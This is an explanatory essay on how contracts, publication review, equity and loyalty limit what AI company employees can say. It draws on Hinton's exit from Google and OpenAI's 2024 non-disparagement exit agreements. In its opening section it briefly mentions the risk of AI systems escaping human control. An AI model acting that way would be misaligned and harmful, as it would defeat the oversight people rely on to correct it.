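# Leaving an AI company to speak, publish or advocate freely about AI risk

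## What limits the speech of people who work at AI companies

Since 2023, several researchers have left Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, saying they wanted to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence without an employer's constraints. All three are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models. Google does much of this work at Google DeepMind. The risks range from misuse of the models, such as in cyberattacks, to systems that escape human control. The companies acknowledge these risks too. When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. What employees are free to say matters because they can see things that outsiders can't, such as how an unreleased model did in its safety tests.

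People who leave AI companies want different freedoms. Some want to speak publicly, by giving interviews and criticising the company by name. Some want to publish research papers and essays without asking anyone first. Others want to advocate for a law or for a slowdown in AI development. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 to publish and advocate, as he explained in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He had advised its executives and board on readiness for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). In the same post, he was still positive about working at OpenAI, answering "in many/most cases, yes" to the question of whether people should.

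The obstacles also differ. Contracts forbid certain statements. Companies require approval before staff publish or give interviews. Employees' money can depend on staying on good terms with the company. Some people feel loyal to colleagues, or have a conflict of interest that makes listeners discount what they say. A hypothetical employee, Ruth, helps distinguish these obstacles. She has worked for two and a half years as a safety researcher at a frontier AI company whose shares don't trade on any exchange. She believes her company shortened the tests of its latest model to meet a launch date. She would like to tell a newspaper about this, publish a paper comparing how AI companies test their models, and campaign for a law that requires outside testing.

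### Contracts

When Ruth joined, she signed a confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which is a promise not to disclose specified non-public information. According to *Using non-disclosure agreements*, guidance from Acas, the British public body for workplace relations, an NDA may be part of an employment contract, part of a settlement or a separate document, and an employer can sue over a breach and win compensation. Ruth's agreement stops her from telling the newspaper how many days the tests took or what they found, but she can still argue for the law using public information. The promise usually still applies after an employee resigns. OpenAI (2026) wrote, when setting out its policy on staff who raise concerns, that confidentiality agreements prohibit both current and former employees from revealing trade secrets.

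A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a company, so it can restrict speech that a confidentiality agreement allows. "Disparaging" is a much broader term than "defamatory", as National Law Review's *Negotiating and Enforcing Anti-Disparagement Clauses* explains to employers, and many courts have held that a true statement can be disparaging. If Ruth said "The next model will finish training in March", she would breach her confidentiality agreement without criticising anyone. A non-disparagement clause may forbid her from saying "The company's published safety report is thin", even though anyone can read the report.

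Clauses that bar criticism of the company often appear when a job ends. During employment, a written promise is less necessary because an employee who insults the company can be fired. Once the person leaves, that threat is gone, so employers put the clause into a severance agreement and make the severance pay depend on it, as The Muse explains. An exit agreement is a contract that a company offers to a departing employee, usually a release of legal claims with further promises attached. Someone who resigns and signs one may be less free to criticise the company than they were under its written rules the week before. They can refuse to sign, but what they lose by refusing varies. Until May 2024, OpenAI in effect tied departing staff's already earned equity to their signature, a practice it then withdrew, as NBC Los Angeles reported. Companies can also impose the clause before an employee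 leaves. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes contracts at Google DeepMind in Britain that bar criticism for life, a term that one employee thought was unenforceable but still expected to silence colleagues.

The law makes exceptions for protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger that meet set conditions, and it forbids retaliation for making them. OpenAI exempts such disclosures from its ban on revealing secrets and names agencies to which staff may report, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's Office. That might help Ruth if the shortened tests broke a law or misled investors. It would help her much less if the company did something dangerous but legal. Partly for that reason, a group of current and former AI company staff published an open letter in June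 2024 demanding a wider "right to warn" outsiders.

### Approval before publishing or speaking

Publication review is a company's check of research or writing before an employee may release it. Ruth's paper might go to her manager, a lawyer and someone in communications. One of them could ask whether it gives away a method, another whether a journalist could turn a cautious sentence into a headline about the company. The company may refuse to release the paper or delay it for months, and the prospect of review may lead her to drop a topic before she starts. Brundage described a similarly diffuse constraint at OpenAI. The company had become so prominent, and so many people examined its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he cared about. Companies may want to clear interviews and public testimony in the same way.

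Company leaders can also object after publication, outside any formal review. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had rebuked Helen Toner, then a member of its board, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Directors have duties to the organisation that researchers don't, so the episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats research staff, though researchers who heard about it could still have taken it as a warning.

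Resigning ends publication review, so Ruth can post her paper the day after she leaves without showing it to anyone. But the reviewers also told her what counted as secret. Now she has to judge that herself, and a mistake could put her in court. She also loses access to the newest systems. Brundage expected the same loss and accepted it because he thought public information was enough to justify a sense of urgency.

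### Money

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or share-like units, which vests over time as the employee stays. Suppose Ruth's company promised her 4,800 units over four years, with a "cliff" at twelve months. If she had left before the cliff, she would have kept nothing. (One contributor to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an attempt to find out which former staff were still under a promise of silence, left OpenAI before the cliff and so never had vested equity there.) At the cliff 1,200 units vested at once, and 100 more have vested each month since. After thirty months Ruth has 3,000 vested units, and she will normally lose the other 1,800 if she resigns. Those may be worth a great deal of money, but she loses them only once, and afterwards the company can't use them to put pressure on her.

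Her 3,000 vested units are a more lasting difficulty, because the company is private and she can't simply sell them. She has to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which equity holders can sell for cash. The company or outside investors buy the equity at a price set beforehand, and the company decides who is eligible, as Morgan Stanley's *Helping Employees Navigate Some Financial Implications of a Tender Offer* explains. Companies often also set a cut-off date for vesting and limit how much holders can sell based on their relationship to the company, according to Carta's *A founder’s guide to the tender offer*.

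In December 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock from staff. Fortune (2024) reported that only people who had received their units more than two years earlier could take part, that nobody could sell more than $10 million, and that current employees would have priority over former ones if too many people wanted to sell. Ruth would meet the two-year condition, but she would lose that priority by resigning.

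Former staff don't always get worse terms than current staff in share sales. In 2025 the law firm Gunderson Dettmer published data on tender offers in which it had represented a party. The median share of vested holdings that people could sell was 20% for current staff and 28% for former staff. The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion* describes a February 2026 sale open to current and former employees with at least twelve months' service. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from both groups in 2026. The terms may well be generous, but someone in Ruth's position can't know them in advance. She needs the company to arrange a sale and let her take part, perhaps years after she has left, and she may decide to stay polite in the meantime although nobody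 has asked her to.

Most of this dependence goes away once a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, as Google did in 2004 and Anthropic did in November 2026. Before its listing, Anthropic's Class A stock had no public market, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most of them must use trading plans that fix the number, price and date of sales well in advance. OpenAI is still private and has delayed its listing until 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A critic who holds OpenAI shares therefore still needs a tender offer to sell them.

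24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026), citing CNN, reports that about 5,100 Anthropic employees, or 96% of the workforce, hold more than $1 million in shares. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill.com, a firm that tracks shares in private companies, said that the prospect of such gains had deterred people from leaving. That is probably true of some of them, but Benson was explaining low staff turnover from the outside, and people also stay because they like the work or believe in it. Even those who stay for their shares haven't necessarily kept quiet to protect them.

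### Loyalty and conflict of interest

Even without a contract, reviewers or shares to restrain her, Ruth may still say nothing. Her manager fought for her project, her friends trained the model that worries her, and she suspects that the safety team will lose influence if one of its members embarrasses the company. Self-censorship is holding back a statement that no rule forbids, out of loyalty, caution or fear for one's career. It leaves no document to inspect, and even the people who do it may not be sure how much they hold back. Resigning reduces it somewhat, though Ruth will still work in a small field among the same people.

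A conflict of interest also affects whether people believe Ruth. If she campaigns for compulsory outside testing while working for an AI company, a legislator may reasonably wonder whether her employer wants a law that smaller rivals can't afford to obey. Brundage thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry, given the financial conflicts, and admitted that his own analysis had surely contained some bias. He also wanted to tell policymakers that AI was improving quickly and that they needed to act, but he wrote that people often dismiss such claims as hype when they come from a company.

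If Ruth leaves, her testimony will no longer carry her employer's name, but she will still gain or lose money from the laws she campaigns for as long as she holds her 3,000 units. To end that financial interest, she would have to give the units up or sell them, and selling would again depend on the tender offer.

### Why companies restrict staff speech

Brundage helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules. He left because the rules had become "too much" for him, but he still thought it reasonable for companies to have some. The first reason usually given for such rules is that they protect trade secrets, since one paragraph of a paper can reveal to a competitor a training method that took months of costly experiments to develop.

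Security concerns also limit what employees can say. According to CBS News, Anthropic warned in its share registration that people might seek jobs there under false identities to gain access to proprietary information, and that outsiders might pressure employees to share sensitive data. OpenAI justifies its ban on revealing trade secrets by citing its technology's implications for US national security.

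Companies also worry that the public will take one employee's opinion for the company's. Anthropic has told investors that its executives' statements have already drawn criticism from influential politicians and regulators. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that the possible consequences it listed included investigations, selective enforcement of rules and unfavourable treatment in government purchasing. Anthropic was writing about its leaders and its official positions, but a headline that begins "Anthropic researcher says" could plausibly do similar damage, so an employer may want to see such remarks beforehand without having anything to hide.

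These arguments support some of the limits much better than others. Trade secrets and security are good reasons for a confidentiality agreement and a review that looks for secrets, but not for forbidding Ruth to call a published safety report thin. The worry about mistaken attribution is a reason to ask her for a disclaimer or for notice before an interview, but it is much weaker once she resigns and speaks only for herself. A non-disparagement clause that continues after the job therefore needs another defence. The usual one is that a company that pays to settle a dispute wants the dispute to end there. That makes sense for a settlement with one aggrieved employee, but it is much harder to apply to a whole workforce with no dispute to settle, when the subject of the criticism may be a danger to the public.

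### How far to trust a resignation statement

Most of what outsiders know about these limits comes from people who announce that they are leaving. These announcements are imperfect evidence because people rarely leave for one reason. Brundage wrote that he had no time for some research and faced constraints on publishing it, that he wanted to be less biased, and that he had done much of what he came to do. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most and wrote that "each played some role", so his account doesn't show that he would have stayed under looser publication rules.

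Other resignation statements are vaguer. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter in which he described a world in peril from a series of connected crises, including AI. He felt called to writing and wanted to take a degree in poetry and devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech", according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that he hadn't specified why he was leaving. A count of people who left AI companies to speak freely could reasonably include or exclude him.

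The people under the tightest restrictions may be unable to describe them. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former staff even to acknowledge that it existed. A former employee's silence could therefore mean that they are content, indifferent or bound by such an agreement. A friendly farewell is hard to interpret for the same reason, particularly if its writer still has shares to sell. Outsiders can also guess wrong. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had to remove three people who reported that they had never signed, and a fourth who said she had recently been released. A published contract, or a former employee's plain account of what they did and didn't sign, is better evidence than the tone of a goodbye letter.

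## Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the last week of April 2023, aged 75, and is probably the best-known person to have left an AI company saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI. He had spent half a century working on neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units and underlie today's chatbots. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, and later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. He has explained his departure in several long interviews, and his account doesn't match the popular story very well.

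### Ten years at Google

Hinton told the podcast host Steven Bartlett in June 2025 that he joined Google for the money (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). He has a son with learning difficulties and wanted several million dollars to make sure his son would never be homeless, which he couldn't earn as an academic. In 2012 he and two students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, had built a neural network that was unusually good at recognising objects in photographs. They set up a company and auctioned it, and Google bought it for US$44 million, according to Startup Daily. Hinton started at Google in 2013 and divided his time between the company and the University of Toronto, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He recalled that Google let him work on more or less whatever he liked.

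Hinton made at least one serious objection in private. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work with the US military. Hinton also objected to the work, but he didn't sign. According to The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out about risks* (2023), he spoke to Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who told him that he was also a bit upset about it. This could be an early case of self-censorship, but Hinton may just have thought that complaining directly to a founder would work better than signing a petition. He said at the time that Google wasn't pursuing the work.

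Hinton spoke publicly about AI's dangers while he still worked at Google. In a 2021 speech to graduates in Mumbai, he warned about weapons that choose their own targets. He found them "much more terrifying" than robots taking over, which he thought was a very long way off, according to CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*. In March 2023, he voiced his worries about AI on CBS (Fortune, 2023).

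By then Hinton had changed his mind about how soon AI might surpass human intelligence. According to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), he had been trying to reduce the huge amount of energy AI uses by making it work more like a brain. His system used less power but performed worse, and it could pass on what it knew only slowly, as a human teacher does. By contrast, thousands of identical copies of an ordinary digital model can each learn something different and share it almost immediately. Hinton concluded that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence. Around the same time, a Google model called PaLM explained why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a sign of real understanding. He had once expected AI to need 30 to 50 years or more to become smarter than people, but he now thought it might take between five and 20.

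### The announcement and the correction

Android Central's *The 'Godfather of AI' quits Google, fears where things are headed* reports that Hinton told Google he was leaving about a month before the news came out, and that he also talked to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The New York Times reported his departure on 1 May 2023. He told the newspaper he worried about bad actors misusing AI, lost jobs, and a world in which many people would "not be able to know what is true anymore".

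Later that day Hinton posted a correction on Twitter. He thought the reporter, Cade Metz, had implied that he left Google to criticise it. He wrote that he had actually left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had acted very responsibly.

A warning about AI can hurt a company without criticising it. Hinton didn't have to mention Google when he said that people might soon be unable to tell what was true, but Google had just released its own chatbot, Bard. He felt that he had to consider how such remarks would affect his employer. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* reported that he told MIT Technology Review he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about how it interacted with Google's business, and that he couldn't do so while Google paid him.

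Google's response was friendly. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and Hinton's supervisor, credited him with "foundational breakthroughs," thanked him for a decade of contributions, and said that Google remained committed to a responsible approach to AI. "I'll miss him, and I wish him well!" he wrote, according to The Millennial Source's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?* (2023). In the remarks the press quoted, Dean didn't dispute Hinton's warnings or his reasons for leaving.

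Hinton gave a fuller explanation to Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, an interview that began ten minutes after the news broke. He said his reasons were complicated and gave three. He was 75 and was finding technical work harder because he had to remember so many fine details. He wanted to tell the public how responsible Google had been, and thought people would be more likely to believe him if he no longer worked there. He also wanted to escape the self-censorship he considered inevitable in any organisation, even one that doesn't tell its staff what to say.

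The second of these reasons is a conflict of interest. Hinton worried that people would discount his praise of Google if he still worked there. He thought Google had been right to keep its chatbots from the public for a long time, and that it released them only because OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had left it no choice. He made the same point about credibility in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, where he also said it was time to retire.

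### What Hinton said two years later

In 2025 Hinton put much more weight on his age, telling Bartlett that he left mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire, and that he was making more and more mistakes when he programmed. He said that wanting to talk freely at a conference organised by MIT Technology Review had determined only the exact date. The dates support this, since MIT Sloan reported that he spoke at the conference, EmTech Digital, two days after the New York Times article.

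When Bartlett asked Hinton whether he could have talked about AI safety while at Google, Hinton said he could have. He said Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety, and had told him he could do whatever he liked on the subject. A month later, in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he said the media loved the story of an honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth, but "it's a myth". He said his boss had proposed that he stay, do safety research and say what he liked, but he declined because it didn't feel right.

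These interviews probably don't contradict what Hinton told MIT Technology Review in 2023, that he couldn't speak as he wanted while Google paid him. He had already told Lazarus that the restraint was his own and didn't depend on any orders from Google, so by "can't" he probably meant that he couldn't do it in good conscience. The order of his reasons changed more clearly. His tweet mentioned only the wish to speak, while in 2025 he put retirement first. But this change is also smaller than it looks. Age was the first reason he gave Lazarus on the day of the news, and the tweet was a reply to a claim about Google, so he had little reason to mention his age.

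### Did Google silence him?

Many people took his departure to mean that Google had kept him quiet. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) said he wanted to speak "free of any employment restrictions". Startup Daily wrote that he was leaving so he could talk without Google's executives "breathing down his neck".

The same idea persisted into 2025, in the publicity for an interview in which Hinton rejected it. The description of The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), his interview with Bartlett, promised to explain how speaking out "got him SILENCED". In the opening trailer, transcribed in Metacast's *Godfather of AI*, Hinton is asked why he left Google and answers that he wanted to talk freely at a conference. The trailer omits what he said first in the full interview, that he mainly wanted to retire.

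The available evidence suggests that Google did not silence Hinton. He spoke about AI's risks on television while he worked there. He has not described any threat or order to keep quiet, and he says the company offered him more freedom if he stayed. The closest thing to pressure that has been reported came from Aaron Brindle, who had long handled Hinton's press relations at Google. According to Toronto Life, Brindle gently advised him before he went public that his warnings might overshadow everything else he had achieved. Hinton ignored the advice and said he didn't really care about his legacy.

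The account of Google's offer comes only from Hinton, who gave it two years later and is fond of the company. Still, he told two interviewers the same thing, and it matches what he said about self-censorship in 2023. A more serious weakness is that Google never had to keep its promise. In October 2023, Hinton and 23 other experts called on the leading AI companies to spend a third of their research and development budgets on making their systems safe and ethical. It's hard to know how Google would have reacted if one of its own senior researchers had signed that letter, or how long a boss's informal assurance would have lasted after a few more such letters.

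Hinton's treatment also does not show that other staff at Google could speak freely. The company reviews research papers before publication, and some of its British AI staff have contracts that bar them from ever criticising it. In July 2022 it fired an engineer who had claimed that one of its unreleased AI systems was sentient, saying that he had broken its employment and data security policies. CNN mentioned the engineer in its report on Hinton, but the comparison is of limited use because the engineer was talking about an unreleased product, whereas Hinton's warnings were mostly general arguments about how digital systems learn and what goals they might develop. He could make those arguments without revealing secrets, so a confidentiality agreement would hardly have restrained him.

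### Self-censorship when the boss says yes

The self-censorship that Hinton described in 2025 has two sources, loyalty and money, which he tends not to separate. He told Bartlett that it felt wrong to say things that would damage the company, "even if you could get away with it". Someone who holds back out of loyalty knows what he thinks and chooses not to say all of it. Hinton also told One Decision that you can't take a company's money without its interests influencing you. This influence may be worse, because it can change what a person believes, and he may never notice that he had something to hold back.

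Google's offer wouldn't have solved either problem. An employer can promise not to punish an employee for what he says, but it can't stop him from caring about the company, especially while paying him. That is why Hinton could think Google generous and still feel he had to leave.

It's much harder to say how much Hinton was holding back. He sounded far more alarmed after he left, but he had changed his mind only shortly before. When he said in 2021 that a robot takeover was a very long way off, he believed it. Much of the difference therefore comes from his new beliefs and has nothing to do with his employer. Kate McCann, one of the hosts of One Decision, asked him what he had been unable to say at Google. He didn't give an example. He talked about other people in big companies who play down the risks in public, and then explained that the story of the honest scientist was a myth. Perhaps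 he hadn't withheld any particular statement but had been slightly cautious in everything he said.

Hinton's affection for former colleagues may still influence what he says about them, even though he has left Google and now says he is responsible to nobody. In the same answer, he praised Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as someone who really understands the risks and wants to do something about them. Hinton may well be right about Hassabis, but a listener can't tell how much affection influences any given remark.

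### How much retirement explains

The most skeptical interpretation is that Hinton simply retired and newspapers presented it as a protest. He had earned the money he joined Google to make, could no longer program well, and now says age was his main reason for leaving. If he would have left within a year or so anyway, we can learn little from his departure about working at an AI company.

Hinton's wish to retire largely explains why he left Google, but it doesn't explain why he refused the company's offer to let him keep his job, think about safety and say what he liked. Those terms suited a researcher who was tired of programming and wanted to warn people about AI. He has hardly rested since leaving. He warns the public about AI instead, and jokes that he has "totally screwed up" his retirement. So freedom from Google was worth something to him beyond the free time. But retirement and independence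 were both good reasons to refuse the offer, and nobody can tell whether either would have been enough without the other. A 40-year-old researcher turning down the same terms for the same stated reason would be much stronger evidence that independence alone can be reason enough to leave.

Hinton could have meant everything he said about self-censorship and still have retired because of his age. He had unusually little to fear from speaking out. He was famous and at the end of his career, his boss had told him to say what he liked, and he could sell any Google shares he owned on the stock exchange. He still thought that working at Google affected what he could say.

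Junior staff probably feel more fear than Hinton did, since they have careers to protect and can't complain to a founder, but it's harder to predict whether they feel more loyalty. Google had bought Hinton's company, given him the means to provide for his son and let him work on what he liked for ten years. He may have felt that he owed it more than someone like Ruth, the hypothetical safety researcher, would feel she owed her employer after two and a half years.

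## OpenAI's exit agreements and the staff who refused to sign

Hinton said he had censored himself at Google. People who left OpenAI before late May 2024 were asked to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and anyone who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), a report for the news site Vox, made this public on 17 May 2024. Vox published some of the documents five days later.

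### What the paperwork required

At the time, OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units, which are claims on future profits with a capped payout, instead of ordinary shares, according to The National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026). The units vested over time like shares, and staff tended to assume that they couldn't lose vested units.

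A condition in the equity documents made this assumption unsafe. Anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. That phrase normally means a waiver of legal claims, such as a promise not to sue over unpaid wages, so a new recruit could have read the condition carefully without being alarmed.

When someone resigned, OpenAI sent a letter reminding them that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their units, as Vox documented. Besides waiving claims, anyone who signed promised for life not to make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They also promised not to recruit its staff or interfere with its relationships with suppliers, investors and others, and to keep the terms secret "now and forever". They accepted liability for any damage that a breach caused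 the company.

Former staff and outsiders disagreed about what the promise not to interfere prohibited. Some thought it forbade anything that might lower OpenAI's value, which could include helping a government write strict regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, argued that it only stopped people from stealing the company's business relationships. His reading fits the wording better, but a former employee who relied on it would have risked their savings.

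In return for these promises, OpenAI let people keep the vested units they already had and offered nothing more. A contract normally requires each side to give something, which lawyers call consideration. Under the usual severance deal, Ruth could turn down two months' extra pay and be no poorer, but someone who refused OpenAI's agreement could end up much poorer. Suppose Ruth had worked there and her 3,000 vested units had been worth $210 each, the price Fortune reported for the December 2024 share sale. She would have had to choose between $630,000 and the freedom to say that a published safety report was thin.

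Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. Piper thought the agreement explained former staff's silence at the time, but days after resigning, Leike wrote that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as CNBC reported. It isn't clear whether he had signed anything by then.

### Seven days to decide

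In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days instead of 60, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for another week, an OpenAI representative repeated that the company needed a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

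Most people signed. After one man refused the first agreement and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat. In new documents, it warned him that if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He could keep his units but might be unable to sell them while OpenAI remained private. OpenAI could carry out this threat and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

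The documents that set up the company holding the staff's equity also let OpenAI reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it fired, and gave it complete discretion over who took part in tender offers. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) described a clause that let OpenAI buy out former employees at any time for "Fair Market Value". Former staff said that whenever they received units, they had to send the US tax authority a document putting the units' fair market value at $0. They asked whether OpenAI could therefore take the units for nothing.

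OpenAI said it had never forced anyone to sell at $0. A buyout at that price would also have been hard to defend, because a new claim on future profits can reasonably have a taxable value of zero when an employee receives it and still be worth a lot years later. But people who had just learned what "general release" meant had little reason to trust OpenAI's interpretation of other terms.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

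By 18 April 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher later known for his forecasts of AI progress, had announced that he had left OpenAI. He said he quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He refused to sign the exit agreement.

In online comments that spring, he wrote that the equity he had given up was hard to value but would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. He meant 85% of the total including the equity. At that percentage, the equity was worth nearly six times everything else the family owned. He added that they were doing fine and asked people not to worry about them.

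Kokotajlo gave up the money because, he explained, he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in the future. He wasn't yet sure what he would want to say, and the prospect of media attention scared him a bit, but he thought the company's most important decisions still lay ahead.

He was also still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he was less free than some admirers supposed. By refusing the exit agreement, he only avoided taking on further obligations.

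Kokotajlo didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. He asked readers to compare his freedom to speak with the good he could have done by giving the money away. One reader replied that nobody who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a leading AI company should lead an organisation in AI safety or policy, because others couldn't take that person's silence about the company at face value. On this view, refusing to sign had also protected his chances of leading such an organisation. The counterargument is that insiders' most valuable knowledge stays confidential whether or not they sign, so he had risked a fortune for the right to make arguments that any informed outsider could make.

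That objection would be stronger if OpenAI's exit agreement had already been public. Because Kokotajlo hadn't agreed to its secrecy clause, he could confirm under his own name that he had refused to sign and what he expected to lose. That helped to expose an arrangement affecting hundreds of people. Other former staff also gave Vox documents, but most of them had much more to fear from being identified. Kokotajlo could hardly have counted on this result when he refused, so it is better evidence that his refusal was valuable than that it was a good bet at the time.

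By OpenAI's account, Kokotajlo kept his vested units. On 23 May 2024, the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. People often say that he gave up his equity, and he said so himself, but he was describing what he reasonably expected under OpenAI's terms when he wrote it. The 60 days may not have run out by 23 May, since that would require him to have left before 24 March. He could still have had trouble selling his units, because the company hadn't yet promised to let former staff into tender offers on equal terms.

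Kokotajlo probably didn't lose 85% of his family's wealth, but he expected to when he refused to sign. His refusal is therefore much better evidence of how much he valued being able to criticise OpenAI than if he had left with his equity secure.

### Who else signed or refused

Kokotajlo is the clearest named case of someone who received the agreement and refused to sign it. When Gretchen Krueger announced her own resignation in May 2024, she praised him for refusing, according to The Decoder. Krueger and two other former employees, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, weren't subject to the agreement, but they may not all have received one to sign. The man who sought legal advice clearly refused at first, but Vox didn't name him.

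Hilton had signed about a year before the story broke. He wrote that he did so "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity".

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and went on to work at METR, an organisation that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are, had also signed. But she couldn't recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. It almost certainly never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it. She sold all of it in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest. She had assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, because suing someone for that seemed absurd.

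The agreement probably still had some effect on Barnes. She wanted a reputation for keeping promises so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information, which METR needs for its work. She also thought other pressures did more to limit criticism of AI companies. Confidentiality agreements already covered anything she had seen inside. Companies could become less keen to work with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. And many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

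Barnes's account suggests that money was not the only thing keeping former OpenAI staff quiet. But she may not be typical, because she no longer held any equity by the time the threats became public, and her account is one person's recollection of her motives. Hilton and Barnes signed similar agreements but would have needed different things to speak more freely. A promise to leave his equity alone would have removed Hilton's reason for signing, while Barnes would still have needed OpenAI's cooperation in her work.

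In the weeks after the story, people compiling a list of former staff estimated that more than 500 might have signed. They worried most about signatories who had moved into AI policy or safety testing, where a government might ask them for a frank opinion of OpenAI. One former signatory, who still had a financial interest in the company, replied that people in those jobs already avoid attacking particular companies so as not to look partisan. That may usually be true, but if a tester found something seriously wrong at OpenAI, the agreement would give them a personal reason to stay quiet, and the people relying on them wouldn't know about it.

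### What Altman and Kwon said they knew

On 18 May 2024, the day after Piper's first report, Altman apologised on X. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, which he said should never have been there. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have," and said the company had been fixing the paperwork for about a month.

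Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave staff a similar explanation in a message that leaked to Vox. He said that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that it was his fault they hadn't noticed it sooner.

The documents make both explanations harder to accept. Kwon and Diane Yoon, who was in charge of personnel, had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement with the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. Altman had signed the incorporation documents that gave the company its powers over vested equity on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the signature page were his.

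Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. They do show that he approved the powers, but not that he had read the clauses. Chief executives sign a lot of legal paperwork prepared by other people, and Altman could also have known that the powers existed without knowing that staff were using them to threaten people who left. But the clauses came up in several places and affected the main form of pay of nearly everyone who worked for him, so they weren't routine. When Vox asked how they could have got into the documents without his knowledge, Kwon apologized for the distress and promised to fix the problem, but didn't answer the question.

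Kwon's position is weaker than Altman's. His letter stated the condition in one plain sentence, and its whole purpose was to tell departing employees what they had to do. He may have signed a template without thinking about it, but then he was careless about the letter's main point. One of the published agreements, signed by Lightcap, was dated 29 April 2024. If the team noticed the problem about a month before Kwon's message, OpenAI apparently kept using the old terms for a while after noticing it.

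Altman's claim that OpenAI never took back vested equity may well be true, but the threat could work without being carried out. Anyone who signed under pressure gave OpenAI what it wanted, so the company had no reason to cancel their equity. The number of cancellations is therefore a poor measure of how much the policy restricted speech.

### The release of former staff

OpenAI changed its position in stages. In its first statement to Piper, on or shortly after 17 May, it said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told her this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was a change, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

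In its memo of 23 May, OpenAI confirmed that vested units were safe and also told former staff that it wouldn't enforce the non-disparagement clauses or the ban on recruiting its employees. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents and apologised for "only changing this language now". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

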